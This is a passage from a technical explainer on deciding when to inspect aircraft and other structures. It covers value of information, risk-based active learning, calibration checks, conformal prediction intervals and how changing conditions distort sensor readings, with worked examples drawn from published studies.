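When the probability of failure is below the repair threshold of one in three, engineers would leave the truss alone without an inspection, so inspecting helps by catching a truss that is about to fail. Above the threshold, they would repair it, so inspecting helps by avoiding an unnecessary repair. Inspection is most valuable at the threshold, where repairing the truss and leaving it alone are equally good, rather than at 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. If the inspection cost 10, it would be worth doing at any failure probability between 5% and 90%.

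An inspection has no value if no finding could change the decision. In an example from Hughes, Bull and colleagues (2022), in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, an invented structure can be in one of four states. A repair costs 30. In the next period, the structure is worth 10 if it is undamaged or has minor damage, 5 if it has significant damage and −75 if it has failed. Combining these utilities with the study's probabilities of further damage gives:

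| State now | Do nothing | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 9.5 | −20.0 |
| Minor damage | 5.0 | −20.0 |
| Significant damage | −11.0 | −20.1 |
| Failed | −75.0 | −20.9 |

Doing nothing is better in the first three states. A classifier that gives a 50% chance of minor damage and a 50% chance of significant damage is very uncertain, but an inspection would be worthless because the owner would leave the structure alone either way. An inspection has value only if the structure might be in the failed state.

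These utilities, like the truss's, would be reckless for an aircraft because they leave a structure in service with a one in five chance of failing in the next period. The value of an inspection depends as much on the utilities as on the model, so inspectors will look in the wrong places if the utilities are badly chosen.

### An imperfect inspection

Real inspections miss damage and produce false calls. Suppose an inspection detects 90% of trusses that would fail and gives a false call for 5% of the others. At a failure probability of 20%, it misses a failing truss in 2% of inspections, and each miss costs 200 more than a repair. It leads to an unnecessary repair, which costs 100, in another 4%. Each kind of error costs an average of 4 per inspection, so the value of the inspection falls from 40 to 32.

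At a failure probability of 2%, a perfect inspection would be worth 4, but this one is worth nothing. Even after it indicates a problem, the chance of failure is only 27%, which is below the repair threshold, so engineers should do nothing regardless of the result. Above a failure probability of about 83%, the inspection is also worth nothing, because engineers should repair the truss even after a clean result.

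An aircraft inspection can reveal a part's present condition, but not whether it is about to fail. In the earlier wing example, the hole had a 10% chance of damage, and repairing it for €25,000 was better than accepting an expected failure cost of about €41,000. If a reliable inspection came first, the airline would repair the hole only if it was damaged. The average cost would be about €2,700, including the small remaining risk from sound holes. The inspection is therefore worth about €22,000, and the airline should open up the wing if doing so costs less than that.

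### Choosing inspections and training the model

Each inspection also produces a training example from a part in a known condition. In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label. The usual method asks for a label when the classifier is most uncertain. Hughes and colleagues instead use a risk-based version, which asks for one when it would help a maintenance decision enough to justify its cost. For each new reading:

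1. The classifier gives a probability for each state of the structure.
2. The program calculates the EVPI of learning the true state before the maintenance decision.
3. If the EVPI exceeds the cost of an inspection, an engineer inspects the structure. Otherwise the owner decides on the basis of the probabilities alone.
4. The engineer's finding becomes a new training example, and the program retrains the classifier.

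Hughes and colleagues tested the method on the invented structure, with an inspection cost of 7. They generated 11,997 artificial readings that ran from undamaged to failed six times, as if someone had repaired the structure after each failure. They used half of the readings for testing and started the classifier with about a dozen labelled ones. The classifier was a Gaussian mixture model, which represented each state of the structure as a bell-shaped cluster. They ran the experiment 1,000 times and compared the method with choosing inspections at random.

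As in the truss test, the score was the share of decisions that were optimal given the true state. The risk-based method reached a high score with fewer inspections than random choice did. Its score then declined slightly as inspections continued, and random choice eventually overtook it.

They ran a second test with data from the Z24 bridge, a concrete road bridge in Switzerland that researchers monitored for a year and deliberately damaged before its demolition. Each of the 3,932 readings gave the bridge's four lowest natural frequencies, the rates at which it tends to vibrate. The bridge's possible states were normal, cold but undamaged, early damage and advanced damage. Cold weather probably stiffened the deck and raised the frequencies. The risk-based method again improved faster than choosing inspections at random, and then its performance slowly declined. It triggered the most inspections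 for a group of readings from the undamaged bridge, because they lay close to the boundary between doing nothing and repairing.

The costs and the probabilities of further damage for the bridge were assumptions. The probabilities printed for the outcomes after a cold reading add up to 1.18 instead of 1, probably because of a misprint. If the calculation used those numbers, it overestimated the risk in cold weather, and the recommended inspections may have been too frequent then.

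### Sampling bias

The late decline comes from sampling bias. The program labels only the readings that matter to the decision, and these are not typical of the structure. In the artificial data, each state made up about a quarter of the readings, but significant damage accounted for up to about 80% of the labels.

The Gaussian mixture model estimates how common each state is from the labels, so it overestimates how common significant damage is when too many labels are for that state. Suppose a reading fits significant damage and failure equally well. With the right proportions, the classifier would give each a 50% chance, and the owner should repair the structure immediately. If 80% of the labels are for significant damage and the other three states have equal shares of the rest, the classifier gives only an 8% chance of failure. The program then chooses to do nothing, and it doesn't order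 an inspection because the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is about 4 and an inspection costs 7.

Sampling bias also affects how the model classifies unusual readings. The model gives a state with few labels a distribution with longer tails, because it has less evidence about that state. Far from all the training data, the longest tail dominates, so the classifier can confidently assign a strange reading to a state with few labels. Hughes and colleagues warn that if that state is "undamaged", extreme damage could be ignored.

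They tried two remedies. In the first, the model also learned from unlabelled readings. One version uses the fact that damage does not heal, so a structure found undamaged at two inspections, with no repair in between, must have been undamaged the whole time. On the artificial data this corrected the proportions, reduced the number of inspections and removed the decline. On the Z24 data it made the decisions worse and led to more inspections. The real readings did not form bell-shaped clusters, so the model labelled many of them wrongly and then trained on those labels.

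The other remedy was a different kind of classifier, the relevance vector machine, which learns the boundaries between states instead of the shape of each cluster. It made better decisions with fewer inspections on both data sets, without the late decline. It was also uncertain about readings far from its training data, so these tended to trigger inspections. However, it was worse than the mixture model at identifying the state of the bridge, partly because the program almost never obtained labels for advanced damage. This did not affect the decisions, since both levels of damage required repair, but it would matter to mechanics who need to know what they are repairing.

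The tests assumed perfect inspections, and the score gave a missed repair the same weight as an unnecessary one. Every classifier had a fixed list of four states, so it would have assigned any other kind of damage to one of them.

### The value of a monitoring system before anyone buys it

Before deciding whether to install sensors, an airline can estimate their value by simulating how the part might deteriorate, what the sensors would show and what the airline would then do.

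Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2022), in *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring*, did this for a simulated road bridge over 50 years. The framework comes from researchers in Munich and Zurich, and its evidence is about bridges rather than aircraft. The water gradually washes away the ground around the bridge's middle pier, and occasional events such as floods cause sudden damage. The calculation has four steps:

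1. Draw a random history of damage.
2. Simulate what inspectors would report and what the vibration sensors would measure, including the effects of temperature and noise.
3. Update the estimated damage and failure rate each time, and order an inspection or repair when the failure rate reaches a set threshold.
4. Add up the costs of inspections, repairs and the risk of failure.

They repeated this for 1,000 histories, with and without sensors, and took the value of monitoring as the difference between the average costs. An inspection cost €20,000, a repair €600,000 and a failure €50 million. Inspectors also made regular visits every five years, but only in the histories without sensors.

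| Situation | Average saving from monitoring |
|---|---|
| Owner knows when sudden damage may have occurred, such as after a flood | €111,000 |
| Sudden damage can happen unnoticed | €142,000 |
| Owner must decide whether to close the bridge for a week after a flood | €1.34 million |

The saving is highest in the last case because each day of closure costs €150,000. Where sudden damage could happen unnoticed, the sensors helped by revealing it earlier. In one simulated history, the owner repaired the bridge in year 36 with sensors and in year 38 without them. Under a stricter limit, which required the owner to repair the bridge once its failure rate reached 1 in 100,000, the saving was €77,000. This figure is hard to compare with the others because the paper lists inspections every five years for the monitored bridge in this case, possibly by mistake.

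Kamariotis and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit. They do not subtract the cost of the monitoring system from the savings, and they assume that the sensors work for 50 years and that the owner trusts them completely, which they call unrealistic. They also used the same model of the bridge to simulate the readings and to interpret them, so the study could not show the cost of a wrong model.

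Silionis and Anyfantis (2025), in *A Value of Information-based assessment of strain-based thickness loss monitoring*, applied a similar method to a cargo ship, so this evidence also comes from outside aviation. Six simulated strain sensors monitored corrosion in the bottom of the hull. They divided the savings from monitoring by the cost of the system, so a ratio above 1 means the system saves more than it costs.

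The ratio was highest when the owner's limit on lost plate thickness was at an intermediate level. With a low limit, the simulated histories were so similar that monitoring added little. With a high limit, the benefit was marginal, and expensive systems did not always pay for themselves. One reading every three months was a better investment than 50 readings, because the estimates from single readings were already accurate enough. That result may not hold on a real ship, because the simulated readings came from the same formula the model used to interpret them, with some noise added, and nobody had checked the ship model against measured strains. The costs were assumed values on a scale from 0 to 1.

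### When the model is wrongly confident

All these calculations use the model's own probabilities. If the model is overconfident, as it can be with unfamiliar data, the calculated value of an inspection will be close to zero even when the inspection would reveal the model's error.

In the wing example, a crack has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a €250 million failure, an expected loss of €500,000. Finding it in time and repairing it for €25,000 saves €475,000. If the model gives a 0.1% chance of a crack, an inspection appears to be worth €475, so the airline leaves the wing closed if opening it costs €5,000. But if one in 12 wings like this one (about 8%) is actually cracked, the inspection is worth about €38,000. The model has then underestimated the chance of a crack, and so the value of inspecting, by a factor of about 80.

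A model that overestimates the chance of a crack tends to get corrected, because inspectors check the part and find sound metal, and engineers retrain the model with the results. When a model underestimates the chance, no one inspects the part, so missed cracks go unnoticed unless they cause a failure or someone finds them by accident. The inspection records can even make the model look reliable, since they contain only the wings it flagged.

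A better classifier helps only partly. A relevance vector machine may flag a strange reading, but a sensor with loose glue could give a reading that looks just like one from an undamaged hole. Simulations run before the airline buys the system don't help either if they assume the model is right.

### Inspections that do not depend on the model

The usual answer to this problem is to keep some inspections that don't depend on the model's estimates. The airline can inspect every wing at a fixed but longer interval, or inspect a random sample of wings. The airline must choose the sample without using the model, or the sample will have the same blind spot.

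Suppose an airline has 200 wings and the model gives each a 0.1% chance of a crack. Inspectors open 30 of them at random, at a total cost of €150,000, and find 90% of the cracks they look for. If 8% of the wings are really cracked, the inspectors have an 89% chance of finding at least one crack. If the model is right, the chance is only about 3%. Finding even one crack would be strong evidence against the model, and the airline should then inspect the other 170 wings.

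With the costs above, the sample is worth its price if there is more than about a 3% chance that the model is this wrong. The airline has to estimate that chance itself, because the model can't provide it. The estimate depends on how much evidence supports the model on the airline's own aircraft, and a new system would have very little.

Independent inspections reduce the savings from monitoring. In one history from the bridge study, no sudden damage occurred and monitoring saved €113,000, which is the discounted cost of the nine regular inspections that the owner skipped. Keeping three of the nine, in years 15, 30 and 45, would have cost about €34,000, or 30% of the saving. For an aircraft, the cost includes time on the ground, and opening a sealed joint can cause damage. An airline can reduce these costs by inspecting the hole when mechanics have already opened that part of the wing for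 other work.

A random sample works best for errors that affect many wings. If only one of the 200 sensors has come loose, a sample of 30 wings has an 85% chance of missing it. A fixed schedule covers every wing. In the original example, doubling the interval to 12,000 flights would halve the number of inspections and still give inspectors one chance to find each crack, if the growth calculation is right.

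## How can one tell whether the stated uncertainty is right?

An airline can check a model's stated uncertainty by opening a random sample of wings and comparing the cracks it finds with the model's earlier predictions. A classifier is calibrated if, among holes it gives a 20% chance of a crack, about 20% are cracked. A model that gives intervals is calibrated if its 95% intervals contain the true crack length about 95% of the time. Both checks need many holes, because finding one hole cracked or sound doesn't show that a 20% prediction was wrong.

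### Calibration of probabilities

Suppose inspectors open 1,000 wing holes without looking at the model's output first, then group them by the chance of a crack that the model had given:

| Stated chance of a crack | Holes | Average stated chance | Cracked holes | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 800 | 3% | 48 | 6% | 3 points |
| 5% to 40% | 120 | 20% | 30 | 25% | 5 points |
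| 40% to 70% | 50 | 55% | 25 | 50% | 5 points |
| Over 70% | 30 | 90% | 24 | 80% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share in each group against the group's average stated chance. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for low probabilities lie above the diagonal and those for high probabilities lie below it. This pattern is typical of an overconfident classifier, whose probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%.

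The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap with each group counted by its size:

0.80 × 3 + 0.12 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.03 × 10 = 3.55 percentage points

The error depends on how the holes are grouped. If all 1,000 were in one group, it would be only 2.45 points, because the holes with low predicted probabilities had more cracks than predicted, those with high probabilities had fewer, and the two differences would partly cancel.

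The measure also treats the 3-point gap for the 800 holes as the smallest, although those holes had twice as many cracks as the model predicted. The evidence for that gap is the strongest of the four. If the model were right, inspectors would have found about 24 cracks there, give or take five, but they found 48. Among the 30 holes with the highest probabilities, the model predicted 27 cracks and inspectors found 24, a difference that could be due to chance.

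The Brier score can be computed without grouping the holes. For each hole, the analyst takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the hole was cracked or 0 if it was sound, and squares the difference. The score is the average over all holes, and lower is better. A prediction of 3% scores 0.0009 for a sound hole and 0.94 for a cracked one. If every hole's stated probability equalled its group's average, the model in the table would score 0.086. Miscalibration contributes less than 0.002 of this, and the rest arises because the model cannot fully separate cracked holes from sound ones.

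A model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Suppose a model gives every hole a 12.7% chance of a crack, the overall share in the sample. Its expected calibration error is zero, better than the 3.55 points above, but an airline could not use it to decide which wing to open. The problem shows up in the Brier score, where the constant model gets 0.111. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, note that such a predictor is easy to certify as calibrated but has no practical use.

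### Calibration of intervals and whole distributions

The usual check on intervals is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside. De Pater and Mitici (2022), in *Novel Metrics to Evaluate Probabilistic Remaining Useful Life Prognostics*, measured it for a dropout network on the four subsets of NASA's C-MAPSS data. On the simplest subset, the 95% intervals contained the true remaining life in 95% of cases, but the 50% intervals contained it in 60%, which made them too cautious. De Pater and Mitici recommend plotting coverage at every level from 0% to 100% and measuring separately how far the curve runs above and below the diagonal.

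Coverage is easy to achieve with wide intervals. An interval from 0 to 50 mm would contain the length of every crack at the wing hole but would be useless. Engineers therefore need to report how narrow the intervals are (their sharpness) along with coverage. On the simplest C-MAPSS data, the 95% intervals were on average 48 flights wide, which de Pater and Mitici consider poor sharpness. However, *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that judging intervals by coverage and length alone has inherent limits, and that shorter intervals are not always better.

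The probability integral transform checks the whole distribution. For each case, it gives the probability that the model assigned to all values up to the true one. Suppose the model's distribution for a crack is a bell curve centred on 3.0 mm with a standard deviation of 0.42 mm, and inspectors measure 3.6 mm. The model assigned a probability of 0.92 to lengths up to 3.6 mm, so that is the value for this crack. If the distributions are right, the values from many cracks spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near both ends mean that the distributions are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean that they are too wide.

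Too many values near 1 mean that cracks tend to be longer than predicted. Checking coverage alone may not reveal this. A 95% interval might contain 95% of cracks, as it should, while all the remaining 5% are longer than its upper limit. Cracks would then exceed that limit twice as often as the 2.5% the airline expects. For remaining life, too many values near 0 are the dangerous case, because they mean that parts tend to fail sooner than predicted.

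Another common measure, the continuous ranked probability score, rewards accuracy and sharpness together:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the model's probability that the value is at most x, y is the true value, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and if the model gives a single number instead of a distribution, the score equals the size of the error. The score can improve even when coverage gets much worse. In the TU Delft fatigue tests, coverage on one aluminium part fell from 85% to 45% while the score improved from 5.40 to 4.97. *Revision and implementation of metrics to evaluate the performance of prognostics models* reviews 19 of the main measures for remaining-life models and finds that nobody has yet proposed a perfect one.

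### Errors that an average hides

Suppose a model's 95% intervals cover 98% of 900 short cracks and 68% of 100 long ones. The overall coverage is exactly 95%, but the intervals miss almost a third of the long cracks, which are the ones that could bring down an aircraft. Short cracks usually outnumber long ones, so they dominate the average.

Prediction intervals can cover the intended share of cases on average and still be too narrow for some groups. Boruah (2026), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, found this in laboratory steel, not aircraft parts. The study trained a model on 437 steel samples to predict, from a steel's composition and heat treatment, how much repeated stress it can withstand. The simplest method gave every steel an interval of the same width, about 98 megapascals, intended to contain the true strength 90% of the time. Averaged over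 50 random divisions of the data, the intervals covered 91.8% of the test steels but only 75.8% of the quarter with the highest predicted strength. The model's errors were about 2.7 times as spread out in that quarter as in the rest of the data, so an interval of constant width was too wide for weak steels and too narrow for strong ones.

A Gaussian process did no better for the strongest quarter of the steels. Its intervals there were the narrowest of the methods Boruah compared, at 89 MPa, and covered just 73.9% of them. An ensemble of 100 models covered only 65% of all steels, because its interval included the disagreement between the models but not the scatter in the measurements.

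Errors can also concentrate in one place on an aircraft. In the Madrid and Airbus study of fatigue life at 38 wing locations, Ladrón and colleagues left one location off their graph because its average error was too large for the scale. The worst errors are in predictions of very long lives, where they matter less. An airline would still want to check each location separately, because the average over all 38 can be good even if the model of one is bad.

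### Calibration judged by its effect on decisions

Calibration errors matter most when they change what the airline does. In the earlier wing example, a repair cost €25,000, and a crack had a 1 in 500 chance of causing a €250 million failure, which is an expected loss of €500,000. Repair is therefore worth the money when the chance of a crack is above 5%. In the table of 1,000 holes, the model gave the 800 lowest-rated ones an average chance of 3%, or an expected loss of €15,000 per hole, so the airline would not repair them. But 6% of those holes actually had cracks, which makes the expected loss €30,000 per hole, more than the cost of the repair. The errors for the other 200 holes don't change the decision, because the stated and observed figures are both well above 5%.

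Zhao and colleagues made this idea precise with a property they call decision calibration. It requires that

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))]

The symbols are:

- p̂, the model's probabilities, and δ, a rule that turns them into an action;
- ℓ, the loss from taking an action when the part is in a given state;
- Ŷ, a state drawn from the model's probabilities, and Y, the true state.

The equation must hold for every loss function in an agreed set, combined with every rule that is optimal under one of them. The left side is the average loss the airline calculates in advance, and the right side is the average loss it will actually suffer. If the two are equal, the airline can rely on its calculation, and none of the other rules would do better than acting on the model's probabilities.

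The model in the table fails on both counts. The airline would calculate an average cost of €17,000 per hole from the model's probabilities, but the true average would be €29,000. Repairing all 1,000 holes without using the model would cost only €25,000 per hole.

Checking a model for full calibration would mean testing every combination of probabilities it might give, and the data needed grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues showed that decision calibration needs far less data if the user chooses among a limited number of actions. In tests on photographs of skin lesions and everyday objects, their correction improved decisions compared with existing methods. They warn that decision calibration holds only on average and guarantees nothing about an individual decision. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) adds that checking it can take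 an impractical amount of computing even with only two actions, and proposes smoother definitions. The computing is probably a minor obstacle for a classifier with three damage states. Agreeing on the set of loss functions may be harder, because the value placed on a life can vary so much.

A more direct approach is to score a model by the cost of the maintenance it leads to. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues, 2023) divides the average maintenance cost per engine by the average time the engine stayed in service, then compares the result with what perfect foresight would have achieved. The paper tests four models on simulated C-MAPSS engines that could be replaced every ten flights. When a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement, decisions based on the best model replaced all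 20 test engines before they failed and cost 1.62% more than perfect foresight would have.

The study also shows that a model can get a good score despite poor calibration. The rule was to replace an engine when its predicted chance of failing within ten flights exceeded a threshold. With a failure costing 100 times as much as a replacement, the natural threshold is 1%. When Kamariotis and colleagues tuned the threshold on the 80 training engines, the best value was 85%, because the model greatly overestimated the chance of failure. At 85% no training engine failed, but at 90% two of the 80 did. Tuning the threshold can compensate for wrong probabilities, but here a small increase made it dangerous, and its value was based on only 80 engines.

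### Penalising late warnings

Overestimating a part's remaining life can lead to a failure, while underestimating it wastes some of that life. A common score for the C-MAPSS data penalizes overestimates more heavily. A prediction that is d flights too long scores e^(d/10) − 1, and one that is d flights too short scores e^(d/13) − 1, with lower scores being better. An error of 20 flights therefore scores 6.4 if the prediction is too long and 3.7 if it is too short.

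De Pater and Mitici apply the same idea to whole distributions. They split the CRPS at the true remaining life and multiply the part above it by β and the part below it by 2 − β, so β = 1.5 weights overestimates three times as heavily as underestimates. This can reverse which of two predictions scores better. One engine had 26 flights left and an average prediction of 29, while another had 82 left and an average prediction of 78.8. The first prediction had the better ordinary CRPS (2.96 against 3.49), but the second, which underestimated the remaining life, had the better weighted score (2.68 against 3.72).

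Neither penalty is close to the ratio of failure cost to early replacement cost for a safety-critical part. If a failure costs 10,000 times as much as an early replacement, β would have to be 1.9998. At β = 2, underestimates of remaining life carry no penalty, and a model that predicted immediate failure for every part would get a perfect score. A score that penalizes overestimates much more than underestimates therefore needs a separate check that the model's predictions aren't causing sound aircraft to be grounded.

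### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Engineers can often correct a badly calibrated model without retraining it. They fit an adjustment to the model's output, using cases with known outcomes that they kept out of training.

Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the T that makes the set-aside outcomes most likely. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities away from 0% and 100%. If the classifier has only two outcomes, the raw score for a predicted probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and T = 1.3 changes the four averages in the table from 3%, 20%, 55% and 90% to about 6%, 26%, 54% and 84%. The new averages are much closer to the observed 6%, 25%, 50% and 80%, and the lowest group is now above the repair threshold. The equivalent for a regression model multiplies every standard deviation by the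 same constant.

Temperature scaling adjusts every prediction with the same number, T, so it can't correct different errors in different places. If the model is overconfident about one wing location and too cautious about another, the best T is a compromise that may be wrong for both. In a two-outcome classifier, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of the holes unchanged, so it can't help the model separate cracked holes from sound ones.

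Isotonic regression is more flexible because it requires only that a higher stated probability never leads to a lower corrected one. It replaces each stated probability with an observed frequency. Engineers sort the set-aside holes by stated probability, give each a value of 1 if it was cracked and 0 if it was sound, and average neighbouring values whenever they go down. Suppose the model gave five holes crack probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 20%, and only the holes at 2% and 20% were cracked. The values are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Averaging the middle three gives corrected probabilities of 0%, 33%, 33%, 33% and 100%.

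Five holes are far too few. With so little data, isotonic regression turned a predicted 20% into 100% and 1% into 0%. A corrected probability of zero is especially dangerous because even a very high failure cost can't then change the decision. Even with 800 holes in the lowest group, the method can't distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crack from none. Both methods also assume that future wings will resemble the set-aside ones.

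### Conformal prediction

Neither correction guarantees how often the result will be wrong. Conformal prediction does, for any model, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps for an interval with miss rate α:

1. Set aside n cases with known true values that played no part in training the model.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error in each case, such as the difference between the predicted and the measured crack length.
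3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
4. For a new case, give the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

With 19 cracks and a miss rate of 10%, k is 18, so q is the second-largest error. If that error is 0.7 mm and the model estimates a new crack at 2 mm, the interval runs from 1.3 to 2.7 mm.

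The guarantee is

P(true value inside the interval) ≥ 1 − α

The coverage guarantee requires the set-aside cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so the chance that it is no larger than q is at least k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The quality of the model affects only the width of the intervals, and a bad model produces wide ones.

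Exchangeability is hard to achieve with aircraft data. A thousand readings of one growing crack count as roughly one case because they share their errors. Cracks from laboratory plates and cracks from wings in service are not exchangeable either.

The probability in the guarantee is an average over all new cases and all the sets of cases that engineers might have set aside. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026), a nuclear engineering paper, notes that intervals can meet the target on average while being much too wide in some cases and too narrow in others. *PRESCCO* (2026), a statistics paper concerned with medical studies, distinguishes the average coverage over repeated studies from the coverage a researcher gets with the one data set available. The two can differ greatly. With 19 cracks set aside and a target miss rate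 of 5%, q is the largest error, and there is about a 14% chance that the intervals cover fewer than 90% of future cracks.

The number of cases also limits how small the miss rate can be. Step 3 needs k to be no larger than n, since there is no error beyond the largest one. That condition simplifies as follows:

(1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, so α(n + 1) ≥ 1, so n ≥ 1/α − 1

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 cases, 1% requires 99, and 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999. For 1 in 10 million, an airline would need 9,999,999 cracks of known length. With fewer cases than the minimum, the only interval that meets the guarantee is infinitely wide. With only 9,999 cracks, q is the largest error, so one wrongly recorded length could set the width of every interval. There is also a 37% chance that the true miss rate is worse than 1 in 10,000.

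An airline that only cares whether a crack is longer than predicted can use the signed error (measured minus predicted length) to get an upper limit instead of an interval. The same formula applies to the miss rate of that limit.

### Coverage where it matters

Two variants of conformal prediction address the uneven coverage in Boruah's steel data. The first trains another model to predict the size of each error, divides each error by its predicted size, and widens or narrows each interval to match. Coverage for the strongest steels rose from 75.8% to 87.2%, while the average width stayed about the same (95 MPa against 98). The intervals widened to about 170 MPa for the strongest steels and narrowed to around 70 MPa for the others.

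Group-wise conformal prediction divides the steels into quarters by predicted strength and calculates a separate q for each. It raised coverage for the strongest steels to 93.5%, but its intervals were 12% wider on average than those of the error-predicting variant. Part of the gain comes from rounding. Each group has only about 22 of the roughly 87 set-aside steels, so step 3 picks the 21st smallest of 22 errors, which corresponds to a level of about 95% instead of 90%.

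An airline could group cracks by predicted length and location. Each group needs its own 1/α − 1 cases, so a guarantee for long cracks needs many examples of them, and these are scarce because airlines work hard to prevent long cracks. Boruah also cites a 2021 proof that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

### Calibration measured in recent studies

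Engineers have used conformal intervals for remaining life since at least 2022 (*Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*), but most of the recent aircraft studies check the coverage of intervals from other methods. Thil and colleagues, who used uncertainty as an indicator of engine wear, report prediction errors but not coverage.

The most realistic test used data from aircraft in airline service. In *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) predicted the remaining life of the compressors that supply cabin air, using flight records from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft systems manufacturer. They trained a Gaussian process on some compressors and tested it on others from different aircraft and installation positions. In three tests, its 95% intervals covered 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of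 cases.

| Study | Data | Stated level | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Pater and Mitici | Simulated engines, four sets | 95% | 95%, 83%, 93% and 81% |
| Sharma | The same four sets | 95% | 93.5% to 95.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Compressors in airline service | 95% | 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% |
| Ladrón and colleagues | Calculated fatigue lives of wing locations | 95% | 95.2% |
| Salinas-Camus and colleagues | Aluminium parts in a laboratory | 95% | 93% and 65%, for two models |
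| Boruah | Laboratory steel samples | 90% | 91.8% overall, 75.8% for the strongest quarter |

Most of the averages are close to the target, but the evidence for them is weaker than their precision suggests. The 95.2% for the wing locations is 80 of 84 test cases. Several cases come from the same location with different assumptions about how sharply stress concentrates there, so the 84 cases are not all independent. Ladrón and colleagues' method resembles split conformal prediction but lacks its coverage guarantee, because they also used the set-aside cases to tune the networks.

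The 93% coverage for the laboratory parts is the average of four parts, which had 100%, 100%, 88% and 85%. The target coverage is also unclear, because the study's graphs show 95% intervals, while the text gives the particle filter's limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would make a 90% interval. If each part counts as one case, a conformal interval based on four parts could not guarantee a miss rate below one in five.

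Zhang and colleagues withhold the fleet size for commercial reasons, so a reader cannot tell whether the 94.8% figure comes from ten compressors or hundreds. Compressors also differ from wings, because they wear gradually and their sensors record the wear indirectly on every flight. None of the six studies compared stated intervals with measured crack lengths. Good coverage at 95% also does not show that the far tail is accurate, and the far tail dominated the failure probability of the 2 mm crack.

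### What simulated failures leave out

The C-MAPSS engines are simulated and wear out according to a formula. Kamariotis and colleagues describe how each engine starts in normal operation and at some point develops a fault that grows exponentially. The simulator randomly chooses the starting conditions, growth and noise. A network that performs well on this data has learned the formula and its noise. Good calibration on such data shows that the training method can work, but a real engine may have a kind of fault that the simulator doesn't include.

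The training and test engines are also close to exchangeable because they come from the same simulator, but engines in a real fleet may not be. Zhang and colleagues point out that compressors of one design can differ in service life by a factor of three or four because of their operating history, maintenance and manufacture. A model trained on one part of the fleet then has to predict much longer or shorter lives in another.

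Real signals are also harder to interpret. In the simulated data, wear causes most of the change in the sensor readings. In the compressor records, the best indicator of wear was the surge margin, which measures how far the compressor is from unstable airflow. But the surge margin varied about as much with speed and flight phase as it declined through wear over thousands of flight hours, so a single reading gave almost no information about the compressor's condition. Zhang and colleagues found a trend only after selecting comparable flight conditions and averaging over time.

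Many studies of the simulated engines, including those by Sharma and by de Pater and Mitici, also cap remaining life at 125 flights because early wear barely affects the sensors. An engine with 200 flights left is then recorded as having 125, and a network can learn to predict 125 for every healthy engine. These easy cases can raise the average coverage without improving the predictions close to failure.

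When a part in service is replaced early, its true remaining life is never observed, so it cannot be compared with the stated interval. The parts that do run to failure are the ones whose warnings came too late. The simulator runs every training engine to failure and records the exact flight on which it fails.

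## What happens when conditions differ from the training data?

Most of the tests behind those coverage figures used data much like the training data, but conditions change once an aircraft is in service. Engineers use the term distribution shift for any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Some shifts make a sound part look cracked, so the airline pays for an unnecessary inspection, while others make a cracked part look sound.

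### How conditions change the signal

Suppose engineers glue a fibre Bragg grating to the wing skin beside the fastener hole. A crack relieves the metal next to it, so the same load produces less strain at the grating, say 100 microstrain (0.01%) less. The wavelength that a typical grating reflects, about 1,550 nanometres, then falls by 0.12 nm. Cooling also lowers the wavelength, by about 0.04 nm per degree on aluminium, partly because the metal shrinks. A 3 °C drop therefore produces the same shift as the crack, and a 3 °C rise cancels the crack's shift. Between −55 °C and 40 °C, the usual range for aircraft structures, temperature alone changes the wavelength by about 3.8 nm, some 30 times the effect of the crack.

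Temperature changes can cause a similar problem in ultrasonic systems, which often subtract a stored signal of the healthy part and treat the remainder as a reflection from damage. Suppose a 300 kHz wave takes 60 microseconds to cross a panel and a 10 °C rise slows it by 0.25%. The wave arrives 0.15 microseconds late, about a twentieth of a cycle, and the subtraction leaves up to 28% of its original amplitude, which may be much more than a small crack reflects.

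Other changes matter too:

- Load changes the strain at the hole, so a lightly loaded wing can give the same low reading as a cracked one. A crack may also close while the aircraft is parked and let ultrasonic waves through almost as if the metal were whole.
- Sensors age. If the strain is 1,000 microstrain and old glue passes on 10% less of it, the reading drops by 100 microstrain, the same as for the crack.
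- Repairs change the structure. A patch stiffens the skin and draws load towards itself, so readings from before the repair are no longer a fair comparison.
- Aircraft of the same type differ in sealant thickness, fastener fit and the exact position of each sensor. A model that engineers fitted to one aircraft can have a constant error on another.
- Laboratory cracks usually grow from a notch in a clean plate under regular loads. Cracks in service start beneath paint and sealant and grow under irregular ones, sometimes with corrosion alongside.

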